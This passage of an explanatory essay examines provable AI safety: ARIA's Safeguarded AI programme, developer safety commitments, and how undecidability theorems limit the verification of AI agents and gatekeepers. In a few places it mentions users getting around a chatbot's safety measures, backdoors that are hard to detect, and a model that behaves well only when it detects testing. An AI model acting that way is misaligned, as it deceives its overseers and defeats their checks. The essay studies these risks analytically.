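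AI can help with the other 40 days by drafting specifications, finding cases where two drafts disagree and turning scientific papers into models. Drafting therefore probably takes less work now, but checking whether a draft is right has not become easier in the same way. AI agents can try thousands of proofs until one passes, because a proof checker rejects wrong ones automatically. No program can detect that a specification omits the fire door, or that forklift drivers behave differently at night than the world model predicts, so these errors have to be found by someone who knows the building or goes to look at it.

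### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme has changed in a way that is consistent with this account. ARIA originally wanted to build a gatekeeper from scientific world models and proofs, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to real systems.

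In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained AI. The programme's director explained in an interview that many of the relevant capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon without it (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

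In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available. ARIA also states that recent progress has refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This weakens the original case, and better mathematics cannot fix the problem, because a gatekeeper gives no protection against an AI that someone else runs without one. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example with verified software that an attacker's AI cannot break into.

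The new plan still includes tools for modelling physical systems and uncertain environments. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One part of the programme aims to help people write and audit these specifications and assumptions. Another aims to find legitimate ways for the people affected to decide which risks a specification should accept.

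The results ARIA has described so far are mostly groundwork. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising applications, which it is now building and testing with industrial partners. The team's world model began with those interviews, which agents that write proofs do not replace. In mid-2026 ARIA was inviting teams to verify security-critical components and other teams to attack them. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has not yet reported a deployed AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee.

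### What developers offer instead

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to show that a potentially dangerous AI system is safe before they deploy it, as builders of aircraft and power stations must. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. They argue that tests alone give too little confidence. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT examined for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

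When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, developers of the most capable models relied mainly on such tests. Some had also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic's 2023 commitments include AI Safety Levels, which classify models by how dangerous their capabilities are. At the second level, a model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, for example by giving unreliable instructions for a biological weapon. At the third, it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited degree. Even extensive testing may miss some dangers. Somebody could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger, and a model might detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

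A safety level describes what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. A regulator could compare a bound on that likelihood, such as one in a million, with a legal limit. But nobody can currently write the world model needed to prove such a bound for a general-purpose assistant, whereas tests are run on the model that people will actually use.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in who can check them. To judge a developer's test results, outsiders may need details that the developer wants to keep secret for commercial or strategic reasons. Anyone with a proof checker can check a proof, and cryptographic methods may allow this without revealing the developer's secrets. As Ammann points out, outsiders would still need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they are assessing.

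## What undecidability results rule out

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out safety proofs for capable agents. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, conclude that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible in principle. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, describe perfect alignment as "mathematically unattainable". Both papers rely on theorems about what one program can determine about another. The theorems are correct, but they concern a verifier that must judge every possible program, which isn't necessary for trusting one robot.

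### From halting to safety

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts or runs forever. If there were such an algorithm, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so either prediction would be wrong. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

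Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. Every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof turns a halting question into a question about the property. If the property is "the robot never enters the aisle", an engineer can write a controller, for any program M and input w, that keeps the robot still while it runs M on w internally and then drives the robot into the aisle once M halts. The robot enters the aisle if and only if M halts, so a verifier that could judge every controller correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For another property, the engineer replaces the drive into the aisle with a behaviour that violates the property if standing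 still satisfies it, or satisfies the property if standing still violates it. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction with a program that harms humans.

Rice's theorem still applies when an agent reacts to its surroundings, if a computer can simulate them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats an agent as a function from a task and a series of random numbers to a record of the interaction, so the theorem applies directly.

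### Four premises

The impossibility argument assumes that the verifier handles every program, always answers and never errs, and that the property concerns unlimited behaviour. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes some guarantees possible.

| Premise dropped | What becomes possible | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited behaviour | A correct verdict on every program, up to a deadline or within a fixed memory | Checking can take as long as running the program, or far longer |
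| Every program | Proofs for a restricted class, or for agents built together with their proofs | Designers must stay within the class |
| Always answers | A verifier that never approves an unsafe program | It answers "unknown" for some safe ones |
| Never errs | A test that is right about most programs | Someone can write a program to fool it |

Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that, at best, people will have to accept a small error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that even a verifier that uses random coin tosses cannot be right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. If it could, one could calculate the probability of each answer and return the first whose probability passes one half, producing a verifier that never errs. Accepting errors therefore helps only if they are concentrated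 on some programs rather than spread across all of them. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can avoid errors entirely.

Errors can be rare on ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of them unsafe, and approved those that did nothing forbidden within a set number of steps. With eight steps, the test missed 30% of the unsafe programs that had 24 instructions. With 64 steps it missed two unsafe programs of any length, and with 128 it missed none of the programs known to be unsafe. This is weak evidence about learned agents, because training or an attacker, unlike random generation, may favour programs that pass the test.

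### What evidence can cover

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that the program never performs the forbidden action, every violation has such evidence, namely the number of steps after which it happens. But no system of evidence covers all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. If the rule is that every customer eventually gets an answer, no system of evidence covers exactly the programs that comply, and none covers exactly those that don't. Answering one customer doesn't show that the program will answer the next, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

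The proof also shows how to construct a safe program that a given set of sound rules cannot certify. The program searches for evidence that the rules certify it as safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Sound rules never certify this program, because it would then be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. Its code is only slightly longer than the code that checks the evidence.

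Yet anyone who knows that the rules are sound can use this argument to see that the program is safe. They can then add a rule that accepts this program, but the extended rules will miss some other safe program. The theorem shows that every verifier misses some safe program, but it does not show that they all miss the same one.

A gatekeeper can be useful without recognising every safe program. It needs a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. The Linux kernel, for example, admits only those small extension programs it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own safety proof, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

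Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules to require an action that can be observed, such as signing a log entry before the program's first write. A finite record can show that the program did this, and nothing it does later can change that. But such a rule stands in for "never leaks data" without guaranteeing it, because a program can sign the log and then leak the data.

### Machines that halt

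Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and look for agents that it doesn't cover. They assume that a "judge" function can determine whether any single output is acceptable for its input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input has L bits, a computer can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result, so it is decidable whether all the network's outputs are acceptable.

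They conclude more broadly that alignment is decidable for any AI system guaranteed to halt, but halting alone is not enough. Pérez-Acle gives a program that takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. It halts on every n, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would solve the halting problem. The network's alignment is decidable because the network halts and has finitely many possible inputs. A chatbot that always finishes its reply but accepts conversations of any length meets only the first condition.

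Melo and colleagues warn that putting a language model in a loop, as agents do, can remove the guarantee that the system halts. They propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also describe how to build agents from a few components with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many verified agents without requiring a verifier that works on arbitrary agents. They acknowledge that the difficulty is in defining the judge.

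### Decidable questions that cost too much

Checking all 2^L inputs is realistic only for small L. With 32 bits and a million checks per second, it takes about 72 minutes. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable limit, but a million computers each making a billion checks per second would need 38 years to do that many. A small colour image of 3,072 numbers has 24,576 bits, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The verifiers in the neural network competition avoid checking every input by bounding the network's outputs over whole regions of inputs at once, which works for some networks but not others.

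A deadline has a similar effect. Anyone can find out whether a program does something forbidden within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct verifier can be much faster on every program. The proof uses a program that gives its own code to the verifier and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so any verdict that arrives well before the deadline is wrong. In a test of eight verifiers, each judged a program written against it, and only the one that simulated the program for the full time was right.

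Real computers also have finite memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, so if it has done nothing forbidden after 2^m steps, it is repeating itself and will never do anything forbidden. A verifier needs only about twice the program's memory to simulate it and count its steps. This contradicts Melo and colleagues' inference that verifying a computer takes a much larger computer, which itself needs a larger one, and so on. The real obstacle is time, since a program with even 100 bits of memory can run for more than 10³⁰ steps before repeating itself.

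Nobody has proved that this much time is necessary. The program that defeats fast verifiers needs enough memory to run them, so it may not fit into m bits. For programs that do fit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case.

Undecidability can also arise with finite memory when a claim covers machines or environments of every size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Engineers may therefore be able to check each warehouse in turn but have no general method for deciding claims about warehouses of every finite size. Some of these claims can still be proved, and the RSS proof, for example, covers any number of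 cars.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers an AI system that checks whether the ambiguous terms in its own instructions can be read consistently. Even a simplified version of this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so Young goes too far in inferring that any system that makes such judgements quickly must be using heuristics and leaving some cases unverified. Proving bounds on the outputs of ReLU networks is also NP-hard, yet tools settle many practical instances within minutes.

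The distinction matters for research because faster computers and better algorithms can make it practical to answer a question that now takes too much computation, but they can't make an undecidable question decidable. For that, someone has to change the question. The distinction makes no practical difference to an engineer with a deadline, because a calculation of 10³⁰ steps won't finish in time either.

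### An incompleteness theorem about complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on verifying even single decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Let x encode an input, the agent's output and a policy, and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. The theorem states that for any sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list, there is a limit beyond which the theory proves no statement of the form

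P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose the theory proved, for some x, that every description of x is longer than 1,000,000 bits. A short program could then list the theory's proofs until it found one of a statement like this, and output the x in it. That program might need 10,000 bits for the theory and the search, and a few dozen more for the number 1,000,000. So x would have a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts what the theory proved.

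The proof is sound, but it never uses P(x). It shows that the theory cannot prove that x is complex, which Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974. This does not affect whether the theory can prove that x complies. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. A policy under which x complies if its first bit is 0 refutes this. Half of all strings comply, including strings of any complexity, and a verifier can certify each of them by reading one bit. Checking a minimum stopping distance similarly takes a short calculation, however complicated the scene is.

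As a remedy, Hasan proposes that agents attach a proof of compliance to each output. The design is sensible, but it conflicts with the conclusion that motivates it. If every compliant output came with a proof that a fixed checker accepts, that checker would be a fixed verifier that certifies every compliant output.

### No general verifier and no verifiable agent

Even if no algorithm can verify every agent, it may still be possible to verify a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about halting, since Turing's theorem does not rule out predicting whether some programs halt. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory could run any program, so Rice's theorem applies to its programs too, but engineers can still prove that a particular calculator program never displays a negative number.

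Some individual programs are very difficult or impossible to prove safe from the standard axioms of mathematics. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Another program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms and perform the forbidden action if it found one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this program cannot be proved safe from those axioms unless they are inconsistent, though it can be from stronger ones.

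An agent that writes and runs its own code could run such a search, but engineers can still guarantee some of its behaviour. Suppose the robot's computer can run any program, but a separate filter blocks wheel commands that would take the robot into the aisle. As with a shield, engineers can prove that the filter works without knowing anything about the program. The combined system can still carry out any computation, so generality alone does not make an agent unverifiable.

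No algorithm can decide, for every agent that rewrites its own code, whether the next version will be safe. But designers can require an agent to prove to a fixed checker, before installing a new version, that the version is safe and bound by the same rule. If the first version is safe, by induction all later ones are. The agent must give up any improvement for which it can't find a proof. The checker can be far simpler than the agent, so the design doesn't need an endless chain of ever more capable supervisors.

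### The wider conclusions

The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and also lets it act when there is not. Their theorem rules out a strategy that does both correctly in every case. It does not rule out one that prevents harm by also blocking some harmless actions, as a strategy that blocked every action trivially would. They anticipate this point and argue that verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. That is a serious objection to world models, but it concerns whether anyone can describe the world accurately enough, which Rice's theorem does not address.

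Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw the widest conclusion, that misalignment is inevitable, and propose to manage it by letting AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. But a particular system may still be aligned even if no algorithm can decide whether each possible system is. The proposal doesn't escape undecidability either, since agents running on a computer together form a single program, and Rice's theorem applies to that program too. In their experiments, language models debated ten ethical questions, with some participants assigned to argue subversive positions. Open models changed their opinions more often and covered a wider range of ideas than proprietary ones. The researchers take this as support for their proposal, but they measured opinions, sentiment and influence rather than safety, and a group that is easily swayed by subversive arguments is not obviously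 safer.

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build guarantees into an architecture from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary models after training. This conclusion follows much more directly from the theorems, though none of the theorems shows that such an architecture could match today's models. Young would add physical limits on speed, force and reach that hold whatever the software does. These limits suit a forklift but wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving harmful advice.
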